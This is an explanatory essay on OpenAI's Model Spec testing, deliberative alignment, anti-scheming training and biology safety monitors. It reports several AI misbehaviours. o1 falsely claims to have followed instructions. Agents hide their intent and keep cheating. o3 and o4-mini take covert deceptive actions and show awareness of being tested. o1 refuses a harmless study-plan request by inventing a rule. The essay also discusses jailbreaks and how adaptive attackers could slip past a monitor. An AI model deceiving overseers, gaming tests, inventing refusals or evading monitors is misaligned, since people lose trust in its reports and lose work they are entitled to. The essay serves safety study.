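OpenAI has reported two sets of results on how well its models follow the Spec. For the first, released with the February 2025 version, it used models and human experts to write difficult prompts for each principle, then compared its newer models with its best system from May 2024. OpenAI reported a significant improvement, which it attributed mostly to better alignment and partly to policy changes, and said there was still significant room for growth.

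The second set came in March 2026 with Model Spec Evals, a collection of test scenarios that OpenAI released publicly. It is designed to cover as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a small number of representative examples. OpenAI charted compliance section by section for a series of models and concluded that the improvements over time were real and broad. It acknowledged a small bias toward newer models, which arose because it had judged the older ones against rules written after their release.

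These results are good evidence of progress in ordinary behavior but much weaker evidence about rare and severe failures. If a model breaks a rule in 1% of the situations where it applies, a test with three examples for that rule would miss the problem 97% of the time. A broad test also shows little about how the model behaves when someone spends days looking for a jailbreak. OpenAI therefore also needs targeted tests for biological misuse. The March post describes its Spec tests as one part of a broader set that includes assessments of specific safety areas.

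### Rules or values

In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a response to the February 2025 version of the Spec, Mowshowitz argued that a purely deontological approach to alignment, one based on duties and rules, "seems doomed as capabilities advance sufficiently". Mowshowitz also worried that rules at the same level could conflict, and that whoever controlled the top level, possibly an AI, could point the system at any objective. If someone replaced the highest rules, a model that behaved well only because of those rules would have no other reason to behave well.

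Mowshowitz did not think the five values resolved this, and described them as still being rules of action. Anthropic, a rival developer, has written a constitution for its Claude models that puts more emphasis on character and virtue, and Mowshowitz thought the difference between the two companies' approaches had, if anything, grown. OpenAI had cut back passages about loving humanity and being curious as part of retiring its style guidance, and Mowshowitz objected that loving humanity is not a matter of style.

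Filters don't fully answer this criticism, because they also apply written rules and so have the same gaps as the safety policy. A model that cared about the potential victims might notice a danger that the policy doesn't cover. But it might also turn away a vaccine researcher whose legitimate work looked alarming, and the researcher would have no written rule to appeal to.

In the March post, OpenAI gave several reasons for explicit rules. One is that OpenAI regards benefiting humanity as its own goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously. It says that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey according to the company's idea of the social good, it would be ruling on morality at a very broad level.

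Another reason for written rules is that greater intelligence does not settle disagreements about values. A capable model can check a proof, but people may not all agree on how much virology it should explain to a stranger. OpenAI argues that if the only rule were to be "helpful and safe", the model would decide what to refuse, and people would have no way to debate where the boundary should be. Written rules also let users tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or intended, and give testers a standard to measure the model's behavior against. OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution together with case law, since general principles need specific rulings to settle difficult cases.

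OpenAI expected trust in more autonomous systems to depend increasingly on broader dispositions, such as communicating uncertainty and reasoning well about human values in context, and did not claim that rules were enough. By October 2026, this idea had become central to the Spec. OpenAI wrote in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgment when their instructions don't cover a situation.

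The new Spec still limits that judgment. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user is about to send an angry email, GPT can point out that they may regret it, but should not treat that prediction as a decision they have already made. OpenAI wants the model to understand the reasons for its instructions without gaining the authority to overrule the people who give them.

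Newsroom America reports that OpenAI has also been exploring new training methods to help models learn the core values, and plans to share results later. Section 8.1 of the system card for GPT-6 Astra, released the month before the new Spec, is titled "Alignment Values Training". The heading suggests that OpenAI was thinking of training in terms of values before it reorganized the Spec around them.

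OpenAI could help narrow the dispute by training two versions of the same model, one with the values training and one without, and testing both on dangerous requests that no written rule covers. It would need to switch off the monitors during the test, since they might otherwise be the reason for a good result. If the version with values training recognized more of the dangers without refusing more legitimate requests, that would support OpenAI's approach. The test would need hard cases. Mowshowitz complained that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on what to do when values conflict.

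Critics would need to show that a model trained mainly on character does better than one trained on rules and the reasons for them. A fair comparison would start both models from the same base model and give them similar amounts of training. It should include jailbreaks, because good character does little to prevent misuse if a user can talk the model out of it. The researchers could also address the worry about who controls the top level by giving both models harmful instructions that appear to come from the developer itself. The character-trained model would have to refuse those instructions while still accepting legitimate correction and shutdown.

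## Deliberative alignment

The Model Spec and OpenAI's more detailed safety policies describe how a model should behave, and OpenAI has to train its models to follow them. In December 2024, OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* introduced a method for doing this with reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought (working notes) before they answer. OpenAI said it had used the method on its o-series, the family of reasoning models that began with o1.

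OpenAI attributed many failures of earlier models to two causes. The models had to respond immediately, even in hard cases, and they had to infer the rules from large numbers of labeled examples, as the moderation endpoint's classifier does, because developers used the written policy only to produce the labels. OpenAI made the same criticism of Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model grades answers against written principles and the grades, but not the principles, are used in training. In deliberative alignment, the model learns the text of the policy and practices applying it.

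### The two training stages

The research paper on the method, *Deliberative Alignment* by Guan, Joglekar and colleagues (2024), starts with a reasoning model that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, without any safety data. The researchers use this model to produce its own training examples:

1. They take a prompt from a known safety category, such as privacy or illicit behavior, and insert OpenAI's policy for that category into the system prompt.
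2. The model answers. Because it has the policy in front of it, its chain of thought refers to the rules.
3. A judge model, which also receives the policy, scores the results, and the researchers discard the poor ones.
4. They delete the policy and keep the user's prompt, the chain of thought and the answer.

The researchers then fine-tune the model on these examples, training it to produce the same reasoning and answer from the user's prompt alone. For instance, an example might contain a request for help forging a prescription, followed by reasoning that cites a rule against helping with fraud. The rule no longer appears in the prompt, so the model has to learn it to reproduce the reasoning. This technique is called context distillation.

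Next, during reinforcement learning, the model answers more safety prompts, the judge scores each answer against the policy, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

People write the policies, but they don't write or label any of the answers. Guan and colleagues saw this as a major advantage, because fewer people are qualified to label a model's answers as the model becomes more capable. They would reserve human experts for evaluation. According to *Deliberative alignment*, an explainer from BlueDot, which teaches AI safety, the drawback is that each later stage can amplify a mistake in the initial setup without anyone having a chance to correct it.

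### An encoded request, from prompt to answer

OpenAI illustrated the result with a request in ROT13, a simple code that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The decoded request asks for an untraceable way to handle payments for a pornography site so the police can't find the owner. The user also tells the model to answer in plain text without printing the decoded message.

In its chain of thought, o1 first decodes the message letter by letter. It then reasons that running such a site might be legal, but that wanting to hide from the police suggests wrongdoing, and the policy doesn't allow instructions for breaking the law. Following the instruction to reply in plain text would mean giving the forbidden advice, and o1 concludes that the user is trying to trick it. Its final answer is a one-sentence refusal.

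The user's prompt contained no policy, so o1 must have learned the rule in training. The chain of thought also let it decode the request before deciding whether to help.

### What the judge does not see

During reinforcement learning, the judge sees the policy, the prompt and the final answer, but not the chain of thought. BlueDot explains that if training penalizes a model for bad thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out of its reasoning and still act on them. *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI's 2025 paper on agents that cheat at their tasks, reports this effect in experiments. Rewarding agents for reasoning that looked acceptable helped in small amounts, but with too much of this training, the agents hid their intent and continued to cheat at a significant rate.

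The judge has access to the chain of thought when it filters examples for fine-tuning, so OpenAI shapes it directly in this first stage but not in the second.

One drawback of hiding the reasoning is that the judge can't check what a model says about how it reached an answer. In an informal test, Brendan Halstead and Alek Westover asked models to work through a program without skipping steps, and then to report whether they had skipped any. The program factors a seven-digit number, which takes far more steps than the models carried out. Over five versions of the prompt, with about 30 answers to each, o1 falsely claimed 123 times that it had followed the instructions, and the earlier o1-preview did so 61 times.

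Halstead and Westover had learned that OpenAI left the reinforcement learning stage out of o1-preview's safety training. They argued that a judge that can't see the reasoning will reward a convincing false report over an honest admission. The result fits that explanation but doesn't establish it as the cause, because the two models also differed in other ways.

A judge that sees only a model's answers may still affect its reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes toy experiments in which training on the answers alone made the chain of thought less revealing. One explanation is that a model trained to write safe-looking answers learns to make everything it writes look safe. OpenAI's precaution of hiding the chain of thought from the judge probably reduces the problem without removing it.

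### The results for o1 and o3-mini

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) compared o1 and o1-preview with GPT-4o, a model that answers without a chain of thought. An automated grader checked whether each model avoided unsafe answers and whether it answered harmless prompts, with higher scores being better on both. One test for over-refusal was XSTest, a public set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

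| Test | GPT-4o | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers, standard prompts | 0.99 | 0.995 | 1 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder prompts | 0.713 | 0.934 | 0.92 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, toxic real conversations | 0.945 | 0.971 | 0.98 |
| Answers harmless prompts, XSTest | 0.924 | 0.976 | 0.94 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, text with images | 0.99 | not tested | 0.96 |
| Answers harmless prompts, text with images | 0.48 | not tested | 0.96 |

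On the harder prompts, the share of unsafe answers fell from 28.7% for GPT-4o to 8% for o1, and over-refusal on XSTest also fell slightly. On prompts with images, o1 no longer refused about half of the harmless ones, as GPT-4o had, but the share of unsafe answers rose from 1% to 4%.

OpenAI chose the toxic conversations by taking the 200 with the highest moderation score in each category. The test therefore measures how the model handles messages that a separate filter already recognizes. It shows little about harmful messages the filter would miss, where the model's own training matters most.

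OpenAI tested resistance to jailbreaks with StrongREJECT, an academic benchmark that applies many known techniques to each forbidden prompt. For each prompt, OpenAI counted only the most effective tenth of these techniques. In its announcement, OpenAI said that o1 improved on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on jailbreak resistance and over-refusal taken together.

OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025) gives exact scores for two smaller models, o1-mini and o3-mini. They scored 0.72 and 0.73 on StrongREJECT, compared with 0.37 for GPT-4o. On three other sets of jailbreaks, GPT-4o already scored between 0.97 and 1, so the newer models had almost no room to improve. On XSTest, o3-mini scored 0.88, the same as the version of GPT-4o OpenAI tested at the time.

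The models differed less against live attackers than on StrongREJECT. In January 2025, OpenAI put a nearly final version of o3-mini in an online arena run by the security company Gray Swan, where people tried to jailbreak models. The average attack success rate was 3.6% against o3-mini, 3.7% against o1-mini, 4.0% against GPT-4o and 1.9% against o1. An attack counted only if the answer triggered OpenAI's moderation API and also passed a check by a second classifier, so a harmful answer that the API missed would not have counted.

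Expert red-teaming showed a clearer improvement. The red-teamers sent the same prompts to anonymous versions of GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. Bioterrorism was the subject of 14.2% of their conversations. Outside raters judged o3-mini safer than GPT-4o in 82.4% of the comparisons. GPT-4o refused 34.2% of the prompts, compared with 56% for o3-mini and 63.5% for o1. OpenAI noted that not every prompt should be refused, so part of that increase may be over-refusal.

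In *On Deliberative Alignment*, Mowshowitz was impressed by the jailbreak results but pointed out that those jailbreaks were designed for models without this training. Attackers would probably develop new ones aimed at the chain of thought. The much later GPT-5.6 Sol resisted biology jailbreaks only weakly, which suggests that good results against old attacks may not last.

### Which stage did the work

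GPT-4o and o1 differ in much more than their safety training, so comparing them can't show how much deliberative alignment contributed. A better test is an ablation, in which researchers leave out one part of the training, keep the rest, and measure what changes. Guan and colleagues concluded from their ablations that fine-tuning on reasoning gives the model a strong starting point and that reinforcement learning then refines how it reasons about safety.

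If o1-preview did skip the reinforcement learning stage, the results in the o1 card allow a rough check of whether that stage helps. In the table above, o1-preview did slightly better than o1 on the harder prompts and on XSTest, and slightly worse on the toxic conversations. Any benefit from reinforcement learning is hard to see in these tests, although it might appear against stronger jailbreaks.

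Outside researchers have also improved safety by fine-tuning on a small set of examples. In *STAR-1*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026) used a GPT-4o judge to select about 1,000 examples of reasoning about safety policies, then fine-tuned open reasoning models on them. Safety improved by an average of 40% across four tests, and reasoning ability fell an average of 1.1% across five tasks.

*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) reports less favorable results. It covered six student models trained on reasoning from seven teacher models, and found that a safety gap remained after the training. It traced unsafe behavior to the base model, meaning the student before it learned to reason about safety. The training had apparently added a new habit without erasing the old ones.

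These early results are now dated, but OpenAI went on to use deliberative alignment for o3 and then built GPT-5's safety training on it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes nearly the same first stage for GPT-5: OpenAI adds the policy to the prompts, has a judge remove unsafe examples, and fine-tunes the model on the original prompts. OpenAI mainly changed the second stage, which now rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows rather than correct refusals.

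### Other languages and codes

OpenAI reported that deliberative alignment generalized strongly to situations unlike those in training. The ROT13 request shows how this could work. If a model translates a request into plain English in its chain of thought, it can apply the same rule to any language or code it can read.

Other kinds of safety training don't always carry over between languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) tested direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Training in English alone did not make models safe in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. Adding other languages to the training data improved safety without reducing general performance. The finding doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because these models did not learn to reason about a policy, but it gives developers good reason to test each language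 separately.

### Does the model understand the rules?

Guan and colleagues wrote that their approach could train models to be "right for the right reasons". Fine-tuning still teaches the model to imitate examples, though these include reasoning about a policy and not just refusals. It is therefore important to test whether the reasoning still works on prompts that don't resemble the examples.

Two results give some evidence that o1 learned more than what a refusal looks like. A model that had learned only that would probably refuse harmless prompts containing alarming words and help with dangerous requests in disguise. On XSTest, o1 wrongly refused fewer harmless prompts than GPT-4o did, and in the ROT13 example it recognized the disguised request.

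Yuan and colleagues got a less reassuring result when they sent o3 two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The model fully answered the request worded like an engineering exercise but refused the blunter one, citing a policy on weapons. The answers would have been equally dangerous. The published part of o3's reasoning about the engineering version does not mention a policy. The model evidently had the rule available but did not recognize that it applied.

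Yuan and colleagues attribute this to training that taught the model to judge the user's intent from the prompt. The same weakness could matter a great deal for dual-use questions in biology.

Models can also remember rules that don't exist. In the o1 card, OpenAI describes a request for help with a study plan for an application to a Chinese university. The model reasoned that this would be academic cheating and that it was not allowed to write the text, so it refused. The model applied a rule to a new case, as the training intended, but OpenAI had no such rule.

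The form of the policy may also be a problem. *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes* (2026) argues that rules written like a legal code can make a model too strict or brittle, and proposes that models also learn from earlier cases.

### Applying the method to scheming

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests AI models for deception, used deliberative alignment against scheming, a threat that comes from the model rather than from a malicious user. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) defines scheming as pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.

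The researchers measured covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They found covert actions in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and in models from Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of o3 and o4-mini to read and reason about a short set of principles before acting. The main principle bars covert actions and strategic deception. Under the others, the model must report violations, treat doubtful actions as violations, and refuse and alert a human if it can't comply.

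To test whether the training generalized, the team used 26 evaluations with more than 180 test environments, which other researchers had built separately from the training environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini, roughly a thirtyfold reduction for each. Some rare but serious failures remained.

OpenAI also ran a test with conversations representative of real ChatGPT use, such as those where a model might claim to have fixed a user's code when it had not. Deception fell by only about half, from 31.4% to 14.2%. OpenAI said it did not fully understand why the improvement was smaller than in the other test. The two tests use different methods, so their rates aren't directly comparable.

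Models often recognize when someone is testing them, and they showed this awareness more often after the anti-scheming training. They may therefore have behaved well partly because they suspected a test, in which case they would scheme more in ordinary use than the low rates suggest. Reinforcement learning unrelated to scheming also increased their awareness of tests.

OpenAI also acknowledged that training against scheming could teach a model to hide it better. Someone who sees only the model's actions can't tell whether it has stopped scheming or learned to hide it. The researchers therefore relied on reading the chain of thought, and urged developers to avoid training practices that would make it less transparent.

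### Does the reasoning drive the answer?

A chain of thought that cites a policy just before a refusal may not have caused the refusal. BlueDot warns that a model may write its reasoning to justify a decision after the fact, or express it in ways people can't interpret. If that happens often, the examples OpenAI selects for fine-tuning may not teach the decision process they appear to show.

Researchers can test whether a model's written reasoning affects its behavior by editing the reasoning and checking whether the behavior changes. In their scheming study, OpenAI and Apollo found that covert actions became more common when they removed passages in which a model reasoned that it might be in a test, and rarer when they added such passages. The written reasoning therefore influenced the model's behavior, at least where it concerned being tested.

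That experiment doesn't show whether citing a safety policy has the same effect on a misuse request. A direct test would be to delete the policy passage from the chain of thought in cases like the ROT13 request, then let the model continue. If it refused just as often, the passage probably didn't cause the refusals.

### Remembering a policy and reading one

A reasoning monitor like the Safety Reasoner applies the same kind of policy, but it takes the policy's text as input and judges what another model has written. The judge in deliberative alignment works in almost the same way, but OpenAI uses its verdicts to change the model during training, whereas a monitor's verdicts can block an answer after the model is released.

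It may help a model to have the text of its safety rules available. *Mitigating the Safety–Utility Trade-off in LLM Alignment* (2026) found no benefit from putting safety rules directly into training data, and got better results from a model that could look up guidelines when it needed them. This conflicts with OpenAI's account, though the training methods differed. A model that works from memory can also invent a rule, as o1 did with the study plan. A monitor may still misread its policy, but developers can compare its verdict with the exact text it received.

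However, a separate monitor that reads the policy would not have helped the student with the study plan, because it can't supply an answer that the model wrongly refused to write.

A policy that the model has memorized is also harder to change because the model must be retrained, although generating the training data automatically costs less than hiring people to write new answers. For the o-series, OpenAI had to update the format of its refusal policies and generate new safety data.

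The trained model and the monitor could share any gap in the policy. They could also misread a clear policy in the same way if the judge and the monitor were similar models. Testing the monitor on answers that the judge approved but human experts considered dangerous would show how often the monitor repeats the judge's mistakes.

OpenAI was already experimenting with a monitor that reads the chain of thought when it released o1. According to the o1 card, OpenAI prompted GPT-4o to look for deception in more than 100,000 o1-preview responses to artificial prompts. The monitor flagged 0.17% of them, and about half of the flagged responses involved made-up policies. The monitor had been 92% accurate on a small set of labeled examples. Wrongly flagging 8% of ordinary responses would have produced thousands more flags, so its mistakes may have been mostly missed deception, or the labeled examples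 may have been unusually hard.

OpenAI's o3-mini card lists deliberative alignment as one of several mitigations, along with filtering dangerous material out of the training data and heightened monitoring. It also says that o3-mini inherited the use of moderation models for "the most egregious content". The card's wording does not make either the trained model or the separate systems primary.

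## The biology monitor on o3 and o4-mini

In April 2025, OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and the smaller o4-mini, along with its first reasoning monitor for biology, which could block answers that posed a biological or chemical risk. OpenAI had already used deliberative alignment to train both models to reason about its safety policies, so the monitor was a second check on models that were supposed to refuse dangerous requests on their own. The *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card* (OpenAI, 2025) covers the monitor and its test in six sentences.

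### Below the High threshold, but close to it

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judged that neither model reached the High threshold in biology or in the other two fields of the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI therefore did not have to produce a Safeguards Report before the release, but it added safeguards anyway.

OpenAI had given a reason two months earlier, in the system card for deep research, a ChatGPT tool that searches the web and runs on an early version of o3. It warned there that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. It repeated the warning for o3 and o4-mini and expected models to cross that threshold soon.

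The test results were mixed. OpenAI ran some tests on "helpful-only" versions, which it trains to answer even unsafe requests. These versions scored above 20% on questions about each of five stages of making a biological weapon, from the initial idea to release. On 350 multiple-choice questions about failed virology experiments, every model beat the average human score of 40%. But on 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, every version of o3 and o4-mini scored below the experts' consensus answers (54%), and only the helpful-only o3 with web browsing scored at least as high as the median expert (42%).

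### The safeguards in the card

The table gives every safeguard OpenAI lists for severe risks, in the card's order. The dates of earlier versions come mainly from OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) and *o3-mini System Card*.

| Safeguard for o3 and o4-mini | Level | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning monitor that can block answers on biological and chemical risk | System | None for biology; a similar monitor for GPT-4o images, March 2025 |
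| Additional human monitoring, for attackers who adapt | System | Monitoring and suspension of users, with extra effort on CBRN, for o1 |
| Filtering of harmful training data, including sensitive CBRN content | Model | Same for o1 |
| Training to refuse high-risk biology requests and answer benign ones | Model | New CBRN refusal policies for o1 |
| Monitoring for high-risk cyber threats | System | Same for o3-mini |
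| More investment in security | System | Same for o1 |
| Better detection, including new classifiers for high-risk biology prompts, to support action against accounts | System | General moderation classifiers for o1 |

Most of the list therefore continued earlier work. OpenAI could already block some content with moderation classifiers when it released o1. The main addition in April was a monitor that could reason about a biology answer before blocking or allowing it. The classifiers for biology prompts were also new, but OpenAI described them as part of its continuing development and did not say whether they were running.

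The data filter may have removed less than its description suggests. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (February 2025) says the company removed a "highly targeted" set of CBRN data with little or no legitimate use. If OpenAI filtered o3's data the same way, o3 would still have learned most dual-use biology, and the company would have had to control that knowledge through refusals and monitoring.

### How the monitor works

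OpenAI says only that the biology monitor is similar to the one it used for image generation in GPT-4o. It had announced image generation three weeks earlier in its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), which describes the image monitor as a reasoning model that OpenAI custom-trained to reason about content policies. The monitor examines an image after GPT-4o generates it and can stop the user from receiving it.

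The biology monitor presumably works the same way on text. OpenAI does not disclose the monitor's size, speed or training data. OpenAI tested the monitor on the results of about 1,000 hours of red-teaming, but does not say whether it also used them for training.

OpenAI does not say whether the monitor reads o3's chain of thought. Reading it could help against jailbreaks, because users seem to have little control over how o3 reasons. In April 2026, OpenAI added a test of this control to the web version of the system card. When users gave o3 instructions about its chain of thought, its rate of compliance approached 1% for longer chains. A user who had tricked o3 into giving a dangerous answer would therefore probably have struggled to disguise the reasoning behind it.

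### The test on 309 conversations

During those 1,000 hours, red-teamers tried to get dangerous biological help and flagged 309 conversations as unsafe. OpenAI then simulated the monitor's blocking logic on these conversations. The monitor missed four, so its recall was 98.7%.

The sample is fairly small. If the 309 conversations were independent and typical of such attacks, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 96.7% to 99.6%. The real uncertainty is larger, because one red-teamer may have used the same trick in many conversations.

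The result also depends on the red-teamers' ability to recognize a dangerous answer. In June 2025, OpenAI wrote that most expert red-teamers lack knowledge of biological risks and may not be able to judge how harmful an answer is, while most biologists have little experience of attacking models. It was using both groups and pairing them for the most sophisticated work. OpenAI did not state in the card who flagged the 309 conversations. If the red-teamers overlooked some subtle but dangerous answers, the test did not include them, and the monitor may also miss answers of that kind.

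### What the 98.7% does not measure

OpenAI acknowledges that the simulation does not cover attackers who try a new strategy after a block, which is its most important limit. Suppose a user can get o3 to write a dangerous answer every time, and the monitor misses each answer independently with a probability of 1.3%. The user then has a 12% chance of receiving at least one dangerous answer after ten attempts, and a 73% chance after 100. Real attempts are not independent, so a user who repeats a failed trick may never succeed, and one who learns from each block may succeed much sooner.

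The GPT-4.5 card shows that test results can depend heavily on which system the attackers were trying to beat. OpenAI built a set of prompts from jailbreaks that red-teamers had developed against o3-mini, on subjects such as extremism and self-harm. On this set, o3-mini avoided unsafe answers only 26% of the time, compared with 63% for o1. The red-teamers who produced the 309 biology conversations apparently weren't trying to get around the monitor's blocks, so the monitor's recall would probably be lower on attacks designed to beat it.

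The figure also doesn't count false positives. A monitor that blocked every answer about biology would have 100% recall but be useless to a vaccine researcher. OpenAI gives no precision or false-positive rate for the biology monitor, so readers can't tell how many legitimate answers it blocked.

For image generation, OpenAI reported both unsafe results and over-refusals. It tested the full set of safeguards, including the model's own refusals, on adversarial prompts. With o3, the safeguards scored 0.98 for avoiding unsafe results, slightly above GPT-4o's 0.96, but only 0.55 for avoiding over-refusal, compared with GPT-4o's 0.86. OpenAI described the models as performing "at parity", which fits the safety scores much better than the over-refusal scores. The biology monitor may have obstructed legitimate users less, but the card contains no evidence either way.

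### Human monitoring

OpenAI's answer to adaptive attackers is one sentence: "We rely on additional human monitoring to address such adaptive attacks." It gives no figures for how many reviewers there are, how quickly they act, or what share of attackers they catch.

According to OpenAI's June post, a block also triggers an automated review, and people examine the case when needed. This helps against persistent attackers. Someone who succeeds on the fiftieth attempt may already have been blocked 49 times, giving OpenAI many chances to suspend the account. But if the monitor misses a user's first dangerous answer, no block triggers a review, so OpenAI needs another warning. The new classifiers for biology prompts could provide it.

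OpenAI also wrote in June that it had used its experience with models such as o3 to improve its technical systems and "work out the kinks" in human review. Human review was evidently still developing when o3 came out.

In Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025), Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that even 99% would not be sufficient and that OpenAI needed "near perfection". Heidecke added that when automated detection missed a harmful use, people would have to find it quickly enough to prevent the harm. He was talking about systems for future models that OpenAI expected to reach High, not about o3. Still, the only recall figure OpenAI had published for its biology monitor was slightly below 99%.

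### The evidence for trained refusals

OpenAI reports more tests of the models' trained behavior than of the monitor, but those tests are less informative about biology. Higher scores are better in every row.

| Test | o3 | o4-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder prompts | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Avoids unsafe answers, harder prompts on violent wrongdoing | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
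| Resists jailbreaks collected from red-teamers | 1 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Resists jailbreaks, StrongREJECT | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Answers harmless prompts | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

These tests cover over-refusal and known jailbreaks, but none has a separate category for biology. The clearest evidence about biology comes from the questions on the five stages of making a weapon. OpenAI says that the released versions of o3 and o4-mini "consistently refuse all operational planning steps" on that test, but the helpful-only versions answered some of the questions correctly at every stage. OpenAI does not report a refusal rate or say that it tried jailbreaks on these questions. GPT-4.5 had already scored 0% at every stage because it refused to answer.

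Training did not make the models refuse all laboratory questions. On a multiple-choice test of troubleshooting and little-known practical knowledge, covering the same five stages, the versions that OpenAI was preparing to release scored above 63%, the 80th-percentile score among experts with PhDs. Answering a multiple-choice question is easier to justify than writing out instructions, but the result suggests that the models would still give much dual-use help. OpenAI said it was still working on training the model to respond more safely to prompts about biological threats.

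For biology, OpenAI had tested the monitor on hostile conversations and counted its misses, but had not reported its false positives. It had no comparable count for the trained refusals. It did have evidence that a failed refusal could be more serious in a stronger model. In a jailbreaking contest described in the o1 card, 6% of attempts to get harmful text from o1 succeeded, compared with about 3.5% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also found that o1 gave longer and more detailed answers once its refusals failed. A monitor that checks the answer is useful in such cases.

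### Outside criticism

The *OpenAI Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models scored how much OpenAI had disclosed about o3. It gave OpenAI credit for comparing helpful-only models with released ones, but noted that the comparison showed only the combined effect of refusals and monitoring, and that OpenAI had not evaluated refusal training by itself.

For biology, it is hard to accept OpenAI's answer in the same document that side-by-side results make the effect of each mitigation "quantitatively visible". The comparison gives no separate result for any one mitigation, and the card does not say whether the monitor was running at the time, so the comparison may show the effect of training alone.

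Stanford CRFM also gave OpenAI no credit for reproducibility, because the company had not released the code and prompts for testing its mitigations. Without them, outsiders can't repeat the monitor test. The UK government's AI Security Institute had early access to a version of the safeguards, but the card contains no results from the institute's work.

Other critics questioned whether the models were below the High threshold. Zach Stein-Perlman wrote in AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* in August 2025 that AI companies' evaluation reports had not supported their earlier claims that their models lacked dangerous biology capabilities. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, raised a related concern after spending 15 days studying how well o3 and o4-mini work autonomously. It was not studying their knowledge of biology, but it warned that outsiders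 can give only limited assurances about safety by testing a finished model.

OpenAI concedes part of this criticism in the card, where it calls its results a lower bound on what the models can do. By July it had become more cautious, and in the *ChatGPT agent* card it treated the new product as High in biology as a precaution.

### Which safeguard had primary responsibility?

The order test favors the trained model, which acts before the monitor.

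The o3 and o4-mini system card never ranks the biology monitor against trained refusals, and its wording doesn't settle which mattered more. OpenAI begins its account of safeguards with the monitor and puts trained refusals under "other mitigations", which could suggest that the monitor mattered more. But it may have put the monitor first simply because it was new. Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI credits the models' reasoning with helping them resist attempts to get around safety rules.

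The release test did not formally require either safeguard, because OpenAI based the release on its finding that the models were below High. If Stein-Perlman's criticism applies to o3, the model's safety may have depended on safeguards that OpenAI had not examined in a Safeguards Report. The card has too little information to show which safeguard mattered more.

For the failure test, OpenAI does not report which version of the model the red-teamers attacked. If they used one with its refusals in place, training had failed in all 309 conversations, and the monitor would have caught all but four. That would be strong evidence that the monitor was the more important protection against skilled attackers. If they used a helpful-only version, the conversations provide no evidence about the trained refusals. OpenAI also does not report how many attempts the red-teamers made in total, so even in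 the first case readers could not calculate how often the model refused.

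## ChatGPT agent and the two-tier biology monitor

In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, a model from the same family as o3 that can browse websites, run code and work with a user's files. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in biology, so the company had to judge its safeguards against biological misuse sufficient before releasing it. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) publicly summarizes the reasons for that judgment and gives separate test results for the trained model and the monitors around it.

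### A precautionary rating

OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the agent met the High threshold. But its earlier models were already close, and OpenAI reasoned that several small improvements could together move a model past the threshold.

The improvements were small on most tests. On the 108 open-ended questions about faulty laboratory protocols, a helpful-only version of the agent beat every earlier model but scored below the median expert. On the 350 virology questions, it did no better than its predecessors.

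SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found a larger difference on tasks that involve finding and combining many sources. It picked ten very hard questions that depend on searching the literature and that o3 usually got wrong. The agent answered four correctly, while o3 averaged 1.5. This selection probably exaggerates the gap, but SecureBio judged that the new research ability would be particularly useful to a malicious user.

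Seven other experts each spent three to five hours with a helpful-only version. They thought it could compress days of research into minutes. They also found errors that could set someone with a little experience back by months and cost them thousands of dollars. In their view, the real threat was a resourceful novice willing to persist.

Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI researcher who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the agent without comprehensive safeguards. AI Lab Watch agreed that the agent might be dangerous and doubted o3's lower rating, noting that o3 had outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties.

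The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework applied to this release. OpenAI required safeguards against misuse and security controls to prevent theft of a model rated High. The Safety Advisory Group read the internal Safeguards Report and found the protections sufficient. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI was rewriting the framework in August 2026.

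### The threat model

OpenAI decided what the safeguards had to stop by working with outside experts to map how someone might acquire or modify a known respiratory virus and use it as a weapon. The High threshold refers only to novices, but the experts also worried that skilled biologists might use the model to work on known threats, so OpenAI planned for both.

The team listed dozens of techniques and looked for critical steps. A step counted as critical if failing at it would stop or badly delay an attacker, if many types of attacker would need it, and if AI could do a central part of the work. OpenAI also considered how attackers might try to get around its safeguards, for example by using several accounts, taking over someone else's, or returning after a ban.

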